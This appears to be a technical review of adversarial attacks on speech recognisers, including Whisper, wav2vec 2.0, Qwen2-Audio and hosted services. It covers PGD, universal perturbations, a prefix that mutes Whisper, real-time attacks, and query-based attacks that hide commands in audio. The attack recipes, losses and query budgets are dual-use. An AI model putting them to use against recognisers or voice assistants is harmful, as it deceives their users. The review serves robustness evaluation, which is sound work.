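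The amount of training data made little difference overall. Shah and colleagues list 960 hours of training speech for one wav2vec 2.0 model and 60,000 for another with the same 317 million parameters. The second model also learned from transcripts that an earlier model had produced (self-training). It makes fewer errors than the first on clean speech and under ordinary corruptions, but its error rate rises more under recording-specific attacks, by 41.0 points compared with 31.1. Because the models differ in both self-training and the amount of data, the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

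Models that are more accurate on clean speech also tend to be more robust, but the link is much weaker for attacks than for ordinary corruptions. Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B has the lowest clean WER in the table, 5.9%, but one of the largest increases in WER under attack. Buyers can therefore learn very little about a recogniser's worst-case performance from an accuracy leaderboard.

### Spanish and speaker gender

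Multilingual recognisers did worse under attack in Spanish than in English. The rise for Whisper large-v2 under recording-specific attacks was 65.0 points on Spanish audiobooks, compared with 43.6 on LibriSpeech. For Canary the figures were 84.3 and 61.7, and for Whisper base 159.5 and 96.7. The datasets also differ in their recordings and speakers, but both consist of people reading books aloud, so they are a reasonable match.

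Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec models are generally more robust than Whisper and Canary in Spanish too. That holds for the small Spanish wav2vec 2.0 model, whose error rate rises by 33.8 points under attack, although it already gets a quarter of the words wrong on clean speech. It doesn't hold for the large one, which is about as accurate as Whisper large-v2 on clean speech but whose error rate rises by 71.0 points, more than Whisper's. The large model is also a second exception to the rule that larger models do better.

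To compare women and men, Shah and colleagues use

log WER ratio = log₂(WER for female speakers / WER for male speakers)

A value of 0 means equal error rates, and a value of 1 means the error rate for women is twice that for men. Across the models, error rates were lower for men on LibriSpeech and the Spanish audiobooks, but lower for women on TED talks, Common Voice and a set of meetings. On LibriSpeech, adversarial perturbations raised the WER of Whisper large-v2 significantly more for women than for men. Shah and colleagues find this surprising, because the attack isn't aimed at any particular part of the frequency range. The test set has only 20 speakers of each sex, so a few unusual voices could have a large effect. The gap also may not be a general property of Whisper, since other datasets show the opposite gap.

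### Loud and quiet perturbations in one average

The adversarial scores average the results at 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. A perturbation at 10 dB has a tenth of the speech's energy and is plainly audible, while many listeners might miss one at 40 dB. Two recognisers with very different weaknesses can get the same score, as in this invented example:

| Rise in WER | 40 dB | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | Average |
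|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser A | 5 | 20 | 80 | 100 | 51 |
| Recogniser B | 45 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 51 |

Quiet perturbations barely affect recogniser A, but they make B get almost half its words wrong. Only the first column, and perhaps the second, is relevant to imperceptible attacks, so the published averages don't rank recognisers by their vulnerability to them.

The average for Whisper large-v2 on LibriSpeech, 43.6, is also surprisingly low. In the 2022 measurements, PGD at 40 dB raised the WER of the original large model by 32.5 points. If large-v2 were equally vulnerable at that level, its WER would have risen by an average of only about 47 points at the three louder levels, even though they allow 10, 100 and 1,000 times the energy. A good attack at 10 dB should destroy almost the whole transcript. Large-v2 may be more robust than its predecessor, and the 2022 figure came from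 only 75 recordings. But PGD may also have failed to find anything close to the worst perturbation at the louder levels.

### Whether CTC models resist attacks or only PGD

As a group, the CTC models in the benchmark had the smallest rises under attack, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to adversarial attacks than encoder-decoder models such as Whisper. Parakeet CTC 1.1B is an exception, because its rise of 71.2 points is the largest in the table after Whisper base's. Its closest relative, Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B, is a transducer, which labels the audio step by step like a CTC model but also takes into account the text it has already written. The two have the same number of parameters and the same 64,000 hours of training data. Their rises differ by only two points, so the output method had little effect in the only pair that is otherwise so similar.

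The low scores of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT must then owe something to other features, such as their training on unlabelled speech, or to the way PGD behaves on them. For a CTC model, PGD tries to raise

L(δ) = −log Σₐ Πₜ P(aₜ | x + δ)

where a is any sequence of frame labels that reduces to the correct transcript, and aₜ is its label for frame t. The attack can make this loss very large by attacking one letter. Cutting the probability of a letter that the transcript needs from one in a thousand to one in a billion adds up to 13.8 to the loss, but the word was already wrong. Whisper's loss has the same flaw. In Whisper, however, one wrong token can also spoil the text after it, whereas a CTC model's other labels don't depend on the mistake. Some of the CTC advantage may therefore be real, because errors stay local, and some may come from PGD spending its budget on words it has already ruined.

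Xie and colleagues provide direct evidence that PGD can miss much worse perturbations on such a model. They attacked a wav2vec 2.0 large model within a three-second window at 20 dB. PGD, which had the whole recording and the correct transcript, produced a WER of 17.0%. A network trained to generate perturbations produced 35.6% on the same recordings, although it received only the first second of each and a language model's prediction of the coming words. The network produced a higher WER than PGD in all four tests in which the perturbation began immediately after the audio it had received. All of the network's perturbations were also available to PGD, so PGD's result understated the worst case by at least half.

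The CTC models also look less robust under targeted attacks. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 recordings and made all three of their fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 models output the chosen sentence every time, with average SNRs of 32 to 35 dB. The later attack on Whisper large needed louder perturbations, with an average SNR of 26.6 dB, and still failed more often. The two studies used different target sentences and settings, but their results don't suggest that wav2vec 2.0 is harder to control than Whisper. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) reports almost complete success for two targeted attacks on every recogniser it tested, as long as the recogniser ran at the numerical precision used to create the adversarial audio.

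The phrase-inserting attack in *GhostPrefix* worked on 96.5% of attempts against wav2vec 2.0 large and 99.9% against the self-trained version, the same two models as in the table above. It worked on 92.1% to 99.7% of attempts against Whisper models. The attack changed 1% to 3% of the words in the rest of the transcript on wav2vec 2.0 and 10% to 21% on Whisper.

Earlier experiments with better-matched models found the opposite of the benchmark's result. Olivier and Raj removed the decoders from two encoder-decoder recognisers and used the encoders as CTC models. PGD generally did more damage to the CTC versions, and targeted attacks on them succeeded with quieter perturbations. For the Transformer pair, the targeted attack always succeeded, at 40 dB without the decoder and 37 dB with it. Olivier and Raj suspected that the decoder only made the gradients less useful to PGD by adding depth,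 an effect called gradient obfuscation. *Hear No Evil* (2022) also found a CTC model significantly more vulnerable than one with a decoder. These recognisers were much smaller than Whisper and trained on far less speech, but the conflicting results make it hard to attribute wav2vec 2.0's robustness to CTC itself.

### Newer recognisers and speech language models

The 2026 results partly confirm the order. Using PGD, Prescott and colleagues found wav2vec 2.0 base more robust than Whisper base at every budget, but their test shares the benchmark's main weakness because it also used the training losses. Under the stronger version of PGD in *TransferBreaker*, the large multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model again had the smallest rise in WER in all three languages, but every model's WER was above 100%, so the remaining gap matters little in practice. The other CTC model, MMS-1B, had a larger rise than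 Whisper large-v3-turbo in Portuguese.

NVIDIA's newer models do well on ordinary noise. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) added music and other sounds to LibriSpeech. At 0 dB, where the added sound is as strong as the speech, Parakeet had a WER of 4.8% and Canary 5.1%. The noise test included no adversarial perturbations. The older Parakeet and Canary models also handled noise well but did badly under attack, so these figures are no evidence that the new ones resist attacks.

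Speech language models, which answer questions about audio as well as transcribing it, are not yet in the ranking. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper large-v3's encoder. They fitted one noise signal to 100 four-second clips and tested it on 2,000 others. At ε = 0.01, the model's transcripts had a WER of 28% against its own transcripts of the clean audio, compared with 21% for random noise of similar size. This test is closest to the benchmark's set-wide attack, in which Whisper large-v2 also lost only a few points. It does not show how Qwen2-Audio would do if each recording had its own perturbation. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* also relies mainly on Qwen2-Audio and calls for tests on a wider range of models.

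## Perturbations made without hearing the whole recording

Projected gradient descent (PGD) needs the finished recording, so nobody can use it to attack a live conversation, where the perturbation has to start playing before the speaker has finished. Xie and colleagues therefore sort attacks by how much of the speech they use. PGD uses all of it, a real-time attack uses only what the speaker has said so far, and a universal attack adds the same precomputed signal to every recording.

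Knowing less can't help an ideal attacker. If all attacks have the same budget and alter the same stretch of audio, the highest word error rates (WERs) they could reach over a test set follow this order:

best fixed signal ≤ best signal computed from the speech so far ≤ best signal computed from the whole recording

An attacker who has the whole recording can do at least as well as one limited to a fixed signal, because they could ignore the recording and play that same signal. The attack with more information can still do worse in measurements, but only if its search missed a better perturbation.

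### One signal for many recordings

To build a universal perturbation, an evaluator takes J training recordings x₁ to x_J with correct transcripts y₁ to y_J and solves

maximise (1/J) Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ, yⱼ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The same δ appears in every term, so a change that helps the attack on one recording is kept only if it doesn't weaken the attack on the others too much. For a targeted attack, the evaluator instead minimises the average loss for the chosen output. The evaluator has to test δ on new recordings, because it may overfit the training set. This is a risk with only a few dozen training recordings, since a 30-second perturbation contains 480,000 adjustable numbers.

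Olivier and Raj used such a perturbation to mislead Whisper's language detector. They took 70 training sentences, ten each in Armenian, Lithuanian, Czech, Danish, Indonesian, Italian and English, and fitted one 30-second signal that made Whisper identify the language as Serbian. They then added the signal to 100 new sentences in each language at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of almost 40 dB, which raised the WER by 20 to 40 percentage points.

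Separate perturbations for each recording raised the WER more with about a third of the energy, to above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian and to 75% or more for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. Olivier and Raj read the transcripts for the languages with little training data and found mostly a nonsensical mix of the true and target languages, so the high error rates there don't come from good translations that merely fail to match the original words.

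The universal signal also did far more damage than the set-wide attack in Speech Robust Bench, which added about 3 to 6 points to the WER of Whisper base, medium and large-v2, even though that average included much louder perturbation budgets. Language detection is probably an easier target because the same wrong token works for every recording. A fixed signal that targets the words directly has to disrupt whatever sounds each recording contains at a given moment.

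### Silencing Whisper with a short sound

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, also looked for one wrong token that would work on any recording. Whisper ends each transcript with a special end-of-transcript token, and if the decoder chooses that token first, the transcript is empty. They searched for a short sound a, played before the speech, that would

maximise Σⱼ log P(first token = end of transcript | a followed by xⱼ)

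Raina and colleagues fitted a separate 0.64-second sound (10,240 samples) to each of eight Whisper models, from tiny to medium, keeping every sample within ±0.02. They tested each sound on 2,939 LibriSpeech recordings not used in the fitting. The share of recordings that produced an empty transcript ranged from 97.8% on medium to 99.7% on tiny.en. A random sound of the same length had no effect.

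The attack failed mostly on long recordings. On the medium model, the recordings it failed to silence had 43 words on average, compared with 17 for the others. It still cut the transcripts of those longer recordings to 25 words on average, mainly by deleting text.

Raina and colleagues also used gradients to measure what the decoder's first choice depended on. When the attack succeeded on the medium model, that choice was more than 20 times as sensitive to the added sound as to the speech, but when the attack failed, the choice was more sensitive to the speech.

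The same sounds silenced Whisper on at least 92% of recordings from TED talks, BBC television and a collection made by volunteers. The sounds often failed when Whisper was translating into English, a task they had not been fitted to. On the medium model, the success rate fell to 51% for German speech and 10.5% for French. The decoder's task setting evidently affects whether the sound makes it stop.

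### Making the sound quieter or shorter

Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and weaker than typical speech, but they ran no listening test and expect it to resemble static. Wong and Shen (2025) tried to make it less audible in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*. They attacked the models tiny.en and small.en on TED talks, first trying to produce an empty transcript, as in the original attack. The table gives the share of empty transcripts for a 0.64-second sound.

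| Amplitude limit | tiny.en | small.en |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100% | 95.4% |
| 0.005 | 100% | 97.9% |
| 0.0025 | 74.2% | 9.4% |
| 0.00125 | 4.1% | 0% |

The limit could therefore fall by a factor of four, or 12 dB, without reducing success on these small models. Raina and colleagues found that larger and multilingual models were harder to silence under tighter limits, so the same reduction may not be possible on the models most people use.

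Wong and Shen then relaxed the aim to partial suppression, which accepts a transcript that stops after a few words. Their attack rewards the end-of-transcript token at any of the first k positions:

maximise the average over t = 1, …, k of log P(token t = end of transcript | a followed by x, earlier tokens)

Partial suppression worked better than the original attack for shorter sounds on tiny.en. At an amplitude limit of 0.005, a 0.3-second sound emptied 88% of transcripts, compared with 38% for the original attack. It did worse for quieter sounds. At a limit of 0.0025 and the full length, it emptied 43% of transcripts, compared with 74% for the original attack. On small.en, its training did not converge, and it almost never silenced the model.

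Counting only empty transcripts slightly understates the success of an attack for which short transcripts also count, but Wong and Shen's WERs are hard to interpret. They report a WER of 97% for tiny.en at a limit of 0.00125, where the transcripts were only about 10% shorter than without an attack and 9% of them were empty. A few very short recordings with long invented transcripts could explain the high WER, and most words in the other transcripts may well have survived. The model's WER without an attack was already about 37%, compared with 5.4% for the same model on TED talks in *Muting Whisper*. Wong and Shen probably counted differences in punctuation and capitalisation as errors.

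### Why prefixes need their own comparison

The results for the short sound, or prefix, aren't directly comparable with those for PGD, because the attacks have different budgets. The prefix silenced Whisper medium on 97.8% of recordings, and an empty transcript has a WER of 100%. Olivier and Raj measured a WER of 38.9% on the same model with PGD at 40 dB. The speech partly masks PGD's noise, whereas nothing masks the prefix, though it is brief.

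The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) doesn't put a prefix and a perturbation spread under the speech on the same scale. Suppose a 0.64-second prefix has an amplitude of 0.02 at every sample and comes before ten seconds of speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.06. The prefix's 10,240 samples have an energy of 10,240 × 0.02² ≈ 4.1 and the speech has an energy of 576, so the SNR is 21.5 dB. Before 30 seconds of speech at the same level, the same prefix has an SNR of 26.3 dB, although it sounds the same. If an attacker instead spread the prefix's energy evenly under the ten seconds of speech, the SNR would still be 21.5 dB, but the perturbation's RMS level would be 0.005, and a listener would hear a faint hiss, if anything, rather than a short burst.

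The success of a prefix also depends on its length, its amplitude limit and the attacker's goal. *Controlling Whisper* (Raina and Gales, 2024) used a prefix to make Whisper translate French speech into English when the user had asked for a French transcript. *GhostPrefix* tests prefixes that insert a phrase or replace the entire transcript. The table combines the results of both papers with those of the muting attack.

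| Effect | Whisper model | Length | Amplitude limit | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty transcript | medium | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 97.8% |
| Translation instead of transcription | medium | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 43% |
| Translation instead of transcription | medium | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62% |
| Translation instead of transcription | medium | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98% |
| Chosen phrase at the start | base | 0.5 s | 0.02 | 45% |
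| Chosen phrase at the start | base | 1 s | 0.02 | 98.7% |
| Chosen sentence replaces the transcript | large-v3 | 3 s | 0.05 | 83.9% |

For translation, the success figure is the average probability that language-detection software assigns to the output being in English. Raina and Gales found that on almost every recording Whisper switched to translation either completely or not at all, so a higher amplitude limit makes it switch on more recordings instead of translating more of each one. The highest limit, 2.0, does not restrict the perturbation, because a waveform only runs from −1 to 1.

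A prefix attacker may only need a sound that people ignore, even if they can hear it. *GhostPrefix* makes some of its prefixes resemble a phone notification or a car horn and plays them through a loudspeaker 20 cm from a laptop. In an office, these prefixes inserted the chosen phrase into 92% of Whisper base's transcripts. Twenty listeners, who did not know about the attack, rated the altered sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for genuine sounds. Listeners certainly hear such prefixes, though some might mistake them for background noise.

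### Attacking speech as someone speaks

A real-time attack can adapt to the speaker, but it has to predict which perturbation will work on words that haven't been spoken yet. Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) trained a network to do this against DeepSpeech, an older recogniser, in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*. They wanted to protect conversations from automatic eavesdropping, which is also why *Whispering Under the Eaves* develops universal perturbations. Under real-time conditions, their attack was 3.9 times as effective by WER as the alternatives they tested.

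Xie and colleagues added a language model in 2026. Their attack on wav2vec 2.0 has four steps:

1. Listen to the first one to four seconds of speech and transcribe them with wav2vec 2.0.
2. Ask Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict the next few words.
3. Pass the audio and both pieces of text to a network that generates a three-second perturbation.
4. Scale the perturbation to an SNR of 20 dB against the speech it will cover, and add it.

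The network was trained beforehand on about 28,500 LibriSpeech recordings to raise the recogniser's loss. During the attack, it produces the perturbation in a single pass, without gradients.

After listening for one second, the attack raised the corpus WER from 2.05% to 35.63%, but this assumes that the perturbation can start the moment the listening stops. On Xie and colleagues' hardware, the calculation took between 0.56 and 0.73 seconds, nearly all of it for the language model. With a one-second delay, long enough for the calculation, the WER was 18.89%. The highest WER with that delay was 28.28%, from a simpler version of the network that listened for two seconds. That figure is a better estimate of what the method can do live, at least when the attacker can add the signal digitally. Xie and colleagues did not test the attack through a loudspeaker.

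The scaling step also uses the true energy of speech that has not been spoken yet. This matters less, because estimating the energy from the speech already heard would typically change the SNR by only 1.3 dB. Audibility is a bigger problem, because an SNR of 20 dB is a loose limit and no listeners took part in the study. The results therefore show what a real-time attack can do, but not whether people would notice it.

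The contribution of the predicted words is less clear. The same network without text reached 15.15% in the headline test, and Xie and colleagues credit the text for the difference. However, when they replaced the prediction with wav2vec 2.0's own transcript of the coming speech, the WER was 23.53%, lower than with the prediction. With a half-second delay, the network without text reached 19.57%, compared with 16.26% for the full version. Extra or more accurate information can't make the best possible attack weaker, so some of these differences must come from how well each network happened to train.

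In a separate test, Xie and colleagues played the perturbations built for wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper small. Its WER was between 4.1% and 4.9%, compared with about 4% on clean speech. This test measures how well the perturbations transfer to Whisper. Measuring Whisper's resistance to real-time attacks would require a network trained against Whisper itself.

### When the upper reference is too low

Xie and colleagues included PGD as an upper bound for gradient-based attacks. In the headline test, it produced a WER of only 17%, less than half that of the real-time attack, although both could alter the same three seconds at the same SNR. PGD produced a lower WER than the real-time attack in 11 of the 12 combinations of listening time and delay.

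Xie and colleagues argue that the language model made up for the information the real-time attack lacked, but that can't explain why the attack beat PGD, which had the actual speech and words. Even the network without text beat PGD in eight of the 12 combinations, and the universal perturbation, which used no information about the recording, did so in three. It is unclear from the description whether the universal perturbation covered only the three seconds or the whole recording.

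The more likely explanation is that PGD searched poorly. It took only 40 steps per recording, and each step was a fifth of the maximum perturbation size, so the steps may have been too few or too coarse. It may also have used its allowed perturbation on words that were already mistranscribed, which the CTC loss allows. The network was trained on the same loss, but it had to find patterns that worked on thousands of recordings, and those may disrupt more of the words. Comparing the losses the two attacks reached would help distinguish these explanations.

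Evaluators could avoid the problem by starting PGD from the network's perturbation and keeping whichever version causes the most errors, so that PGD never causes fewer errors than the attack it is meant to bound. More steps and several random starts would also help. Raina and colleagues needed two or three random starts to find an effective muting sound for the base models, and a single unlucky run would have made those models look resistant. Wong and Shen, who ran most of their tests once, silenced small.en more often at a limit of 0.005 than at 0.01, although every sound allowed at 0.005 is also allowed at 0.01.

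The choice of loss can matter even more. *GhostPrefix* compares two ways of fitting a half-second prefix, with an amplitude limit of 0.02, that should spoil the transcript in any way it can. One makes the transcript that Whisper gives for clean speech less probable. The other ignores the text and moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for clean speech:

maximise the average over recordings of ‖h(a followed by x) − h(x)‖²

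where h is the encoder's output. The table gives the resulting WERs.

| Whisper model | Loss based on the transcript | Loss based on the encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| base | 99.6% | 100.1% |
| medium | 98.9% | 102.3% |
| large-v3 | 16.4% | 103.4% |
| large-v3-turbo | 7.5% | 101.3% |

The two newest models seem to resist universal prefixes almost completely when the loss is based on the transcript, but all four models fail equally badly with the other loss. This may be because the prefix makes them output nothing, since empty transcripts would also give a WER of 100%. The small rises in WER for Whisper under the benchmark's set-wide attack may likewise understate its vulnerability, because that attack also relied on the training loss, and using another loss might have produced a much more harmful signal. The *GhostPrefix* result doesn't contradict the benchmark's scores, since the set-wide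 attack adds its signal to the speech instead of playing it first.

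## Testing a hosted recogniser through its transcripts

Outsiders can test a hosted recogniser such as gpt-transcribe only by sending it audio and reading the transcripts. Several research groups have searched for adversarial perturbations this way on other companies' services. These searches often need thousands of queries per recording, so a search may fail only because the evaluator stopped too early.

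### Searching without gradients

A gradient-free search repeats four steps:

1. Propose a change to the audio.
2. Send the changed audio to the recogniser.
3. Turn the response into a score, such as how close the transcript is to the attacker's chosen sentence.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved, and use the result to choose the next one.

An evolutionary search works on many altered copies of a recording at once. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues, 2018) used one to attack DeepSpeech. In each generation, the search scored every copy and chose parents from the best. It made each new copy by taking about half the samples from one parent and half from another, then added random noise to some of those samples. The noise contained only frequencies above 7 kHz, where human hearing is less sensitive.

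When a transcript came within two characters of the target, Taori and colleagues switched to estimating the gradient from pairs of queries:

slope for sample i ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

L is the loss for the target sentence, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 at sample i and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the loss is 12.000, and raising one sample by 0.001 lowers it to 11.998. The slope is −0.002/0.001 = −2, so raising that sample makes the target more probable.

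A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so measuring the full gradient once would take 80,000 queries. Taori and colleagues measured the slope at only 100 randomly chosen samples per step. If the slopes are similar in size throughout the clip, a step based on 100 of them lowers the loss by only √(100/80,000), or 3.5%, of the amount that a step of equal energy along the full gradient would. A white-box evaluator gets the full gradient from one forward and backward pass through the network.

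The targets were pairs of common English words chosen at random. Within 3,000 generations, the search produced an exact match for 35 of 100 recordings, and most of the other transcripts were a few characters off. Taori and colleagues report the correlation between the original and altered audio, 94.6%, rather than a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the noise is unrelated to the speech, this corresponds to an SNR of about 9 dB, at which the noise would probably be audible as a hiss. They call the attack black-box, but it used the probabilities that DeepSpeech assigns to each character, which a commercial service would not normally return.

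### When the transcript stays the same

Suppose the evaluator sends the same pair of queries to a service that returns only text, and both come back as "turn the light on". Any score calculated from the text is the same for both, so the estimated slope is zero, even if the change made the word "light" slightly less probable. Most small changes give this result.

Larger changes may produce no transcript. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google's speech service returned nothing for a mixed recording of "stop" and "backward", while Google's image classifier still returned "cat" with 89% confidence for a picture that merged a cat and a dog. Many search methods come from image research and rely on the classifier always returning a label. Guo and colleagues found that one such method, which starts from random noise, never produced a usable perturbation for speech.

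If the service also returns confidence scores, a fall from 0.93 to 0.91 for "light" shows that the search is making progress. But a service usually scores only the words it chose, so its scores are a poor measure of how close it is to transcribing the attacker's sentence. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google and Microsoft returned confidence scores, while Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek returned only text.

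Two comparisons on versions of DeepSpeech suggest that access to output probabilities helps targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, two targeted attacks that used these probabilities found perturbations with average SNRs of about 18.5 dB, compared with 12.7 dB for an attack that used only the transcript. But the two attacks worked on only 10% and 63% of recordings, and their averages exclude the failures. Guo and colleagues compared untargeted attacks on ten commands, with perturbations of the same size. On two versions of DeepSpeech, an attack that used output probabilities took 206 and 197 queries, their own transcript-only attack took 185 and 226, and a white-box attack took 90 and 75.

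### Starting from the target sentence

Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem of unchanging transcripts by searching in the opposite direction. Their attack, Occam, starts with synthetic speech that says the target command, which the service already transcribes as the attacker wants. It then makes this audio more like the harmless recording while the transcript stays the same. In effect, it minimises

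distance from the harmless recording, if the transcript matches the target; infinity otherwise

Each query therefore answers one yes-or-no question. Occam first uses a binary search to find roughly where the transcript stops matching the target. It then tries random changes and keeps those that bring the audio closer to the harmless recording while the transcript still matches. It tracks which samples changed most in successful steps and varies those more. Because a recording can have about 100,000 samples, it divides them into groups and works on one group at a time.

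Occam had a 100% success rate on all five speech services, but this is weak evidence about the services because the search starts from a success and never accepts a failure. The five older search methods in the same test also succeeded every time. Occam's perturbations were quieter, with an average SNR of 14.4 dB, compared with 6.2 to 8.5 dB for the older methods. Its results ranged from 10.7 dB on Microsoft's service to 17.8 dB on Alibaba's, with ten recordings for each service. It used 30,000 queries per recording, except on Google, where it used 10,000. The paper's headline average of 14.23 dB also includes attacks on systems that identify speakers.

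At 14.4 dB, the perturbation has about 1/27 of the energy of the original recording. The white-box attack on Whisper large, at 26.6 dB, needed about 1/17 as much energy relative to the speech. The recognisers and target sentences differ, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much more energy an attack needs without gradients.

Starting from a spoken command also leaves traces of it that people can hear. Zheng and colleagues hid commands in songs and played them to 37 volunteers:

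| Service attacked | Sounded normal | Sounded noisy | Heard someone talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| Google | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| iFlytek | 22% | 41% | 37% |

After hearing a clip once, the volunteers recognised more than half of the command in only 3% to 14% of cases. According to the paper, however, these clips took 200,000 queries, far more than those in the main test, so the main test's 14.4 dB perturbations may be easier to hear.

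Zheng and colleagues also ran untargeted attacks, which were much quieter. After only 200 queries, Occam had changed the transcript of every recording, at average SNRs from 28.7 dB on Microsoft's service to 40.5 dB on iFlytek's. An evolutionary method without Occam's grouping came within 2 dB on every service. These are the older results most relevant to whether a quiet perturbation can disturb a hosted recogniser. But any change to the transcript, even a single word, counted as a success, so the results can't be compared with the word error rates (WERs) in the white-box tests.

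### Building a command from fragments of speech

PhantomSound, the attack by Guo and colleagues, gets more information from each transcript by measuring how close its spelling is to the target. It adds fragments of recorded speech, 50 to 300 milliseconds long, and keeps each one that brings the spelling closer. In their example, the transcript changes from "stop" to "stopwhat", "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward".

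The attack then makes the perturbation quieter. It adds several small random noises, one at a time, and checks whether the attack still works with each. Adding up the noises with which it works and subtracting the others gives a rough direction in which the attack still works. Earlier methods used each estimate for one small step. Guo and colleagues continue in the same direction until the attack fails, and only then use more queries to make a new estimate.

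They tested services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, mostly with single-word commands. Untargeted attacks took about 300 queries and targeted ones about 1,500, but only 68% of the targeted attacks succeeded. Occam used 30,000 queries but succeeded every time, and its recordings were whole sentences and songs, so comparing the query counts alone is not a fair measure of efficiency.

Guo and colleagues measured the perturbation's total energy and used 10 as their reference for an unnoticeable sound, because two volunteers did not notice perturbations of that size. A one-second command at a root-mean-square level of 0.06 has an energy of 57.6, so a perturbation with an energy of 10 would give an SNR of only 7.6 dB. In their larger study, 20 volunteers pretended to speak to a voice assistant while a perturbation played. Most of them heard it at close range, although fewer than half considered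 it abnormal.

### Queries, time and money

A test of a hosted service has a query budget as well as a perturbation budget. The query budget limits how long the search can continue. With more queries, the same search can find a quieter perturbation or cause more errors, so reports of a result should give both figures. On DeepSpeech, Occam's SNR rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so the last few decibels took the most queries.

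The table compares the three older attacks. Zheng and colleagues supply the query count for Taori and colleagues.

| Attack | Access | Goal | Queries per recording | SNR | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, 2018 | DeepSpeech's output probabilities | Two chosen words | About 300,000 | Not reported; about 9 dB from the correlation | 35% |
| Occam, 2021 | Transcript only | Chosen command | 30,000 (10,000 on Google) | 14.4 dB | 100% |
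| Occam, 2021 | Transcript only | Any change | 200 | 28.7 to 40.5 dB | 100% |
| PhantomSound, 2023 | Transcript only | Chosen command | About 1,500 | Not reported | 68% |
| PhantomSound, 2023 | Transcript only | Any change | About 300 | Not reported | 148 perturbations from about 44,000 queries |

Success rates also depend on the targets. When Zheng and colleagues ran Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech with ordinary voice commands as targets, it succeeded on only one recording in ten. Most of their commands were longer than two words, and they allowed fewer queries.

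*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a cost of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, or 0.4 cents each. At that price, an attack with 30,000 queries costs $120 per recording. Attacking 1,000 recordings, the number Prescott and colleagues used when they tested projected gradient descent (PGD) on Whisper, would cost $120,000. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues used only ten recordings per service. PhantomSound cost much less: 5 to 12 cents for an untargeted attack and 25 to 60 cents for a targeted one, partly because its recordings lasted about a second.

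Time can be an even tighter limit. Guo and colleagues waited an average of 0.29 seconds for each response from Google and 26 seconds from Amazon, which required the file to be uploaded to online storage first. At these speeds, 30,000 queries sent one at a time would take about two and a half hours with Google and nine days with Amazon.

Cheng and colleagues reduced the number to about 35 queries, but they solved an easier problem. Their attack distorts synthetic speech until people can't understand it, while the service still transcribes the command. Twenty listeners who tried to write down the words had a WER of 80%. The problem is easier because the attack doesn't have to stay close to a clean recording or make listeners hear a different, harmless sentence. The query count also makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it is, because Cheng and colleagues made ten versions of each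 command and kept the best one.

### Whisper tiny as a black box

Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, applied gradient-free search to Whisper tiny. They ran the model on their own computer but gave the search only its transcripts. They used a speech synthesiser, StyleTTS2, to produce speech from the first 100 of the Harvard sentences, a standard set of short English sentences with a balanced range of speech sounds.

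Their method, GATAS, changes the synthesiser's internal description of each speech sound and then generates the sentence again. For each sound, it computes

new description = (1 − κ) × original description + κ × random description

where κ is between 0 and 1. A κ of 0 leaves the sound unchanged. An evolutionary search adjusts the κ values to reduce two quantities, the share of content words that Whisper gets right and the loss of sound quality according to PESQ. It stops early if Whisper loses at least half the content words while PESQ stays at 3.5 or more. Otherwise it continues for up to 10,000 queries.

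Wilbrand Peña and colleagues compared GATAS with three other attacks. The first used the same evolutionary search to mix the waveform with random noise. The second was SMACK, an older black-box attack that alters the rhythm and intonation of speech. They adapted it because it was originally a targeted attack. The third, PGD, had full access to Whisper's gradients. Ten people rated the sound quality of ten sentences per method from 1 to 5.

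| Method | Transcript changed | Average character difference | Queries | Time | Sound quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered synthetic speech | – | – | – | – | 4.92 |
| GATAS | 98% | 0.047 | 5,067 | 222 s | 4.81 |
| Waveform mixed with noise | 99% | 0.695 | 7,039 | 362 s | 1.24 |
| SMACK | 100% | 0.191 | 300 | 224 s | 1.31 |
| PGD | 100% | 0.157 | 200 | 16 s | 3.73 |

The 98% success rate includes any change to the transcript, even one from a search that used all its queries without reaching its goal. It therefore doesn't mean that Whisper lost half the content words in 98 sentences. The average character difference of 0.047 suggests that many changes were slight. In one of the paper's examples, "a grand season for hikes on the road" became "a grand Caesar for Heiks on the road". This change affects about 16% of the characters in the full sentence, more than three times the average.

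Wilbrand Peña and colleagues treat a smaller character difference as better because they want realistic test cases rather than ruined transcripts. An evaluator measuring worst-case error wants a larger difference. By that standard PGD was the stronger attack, since it changed three times as much of the text in a fourteenth of the time, although its audio sounded noisier.

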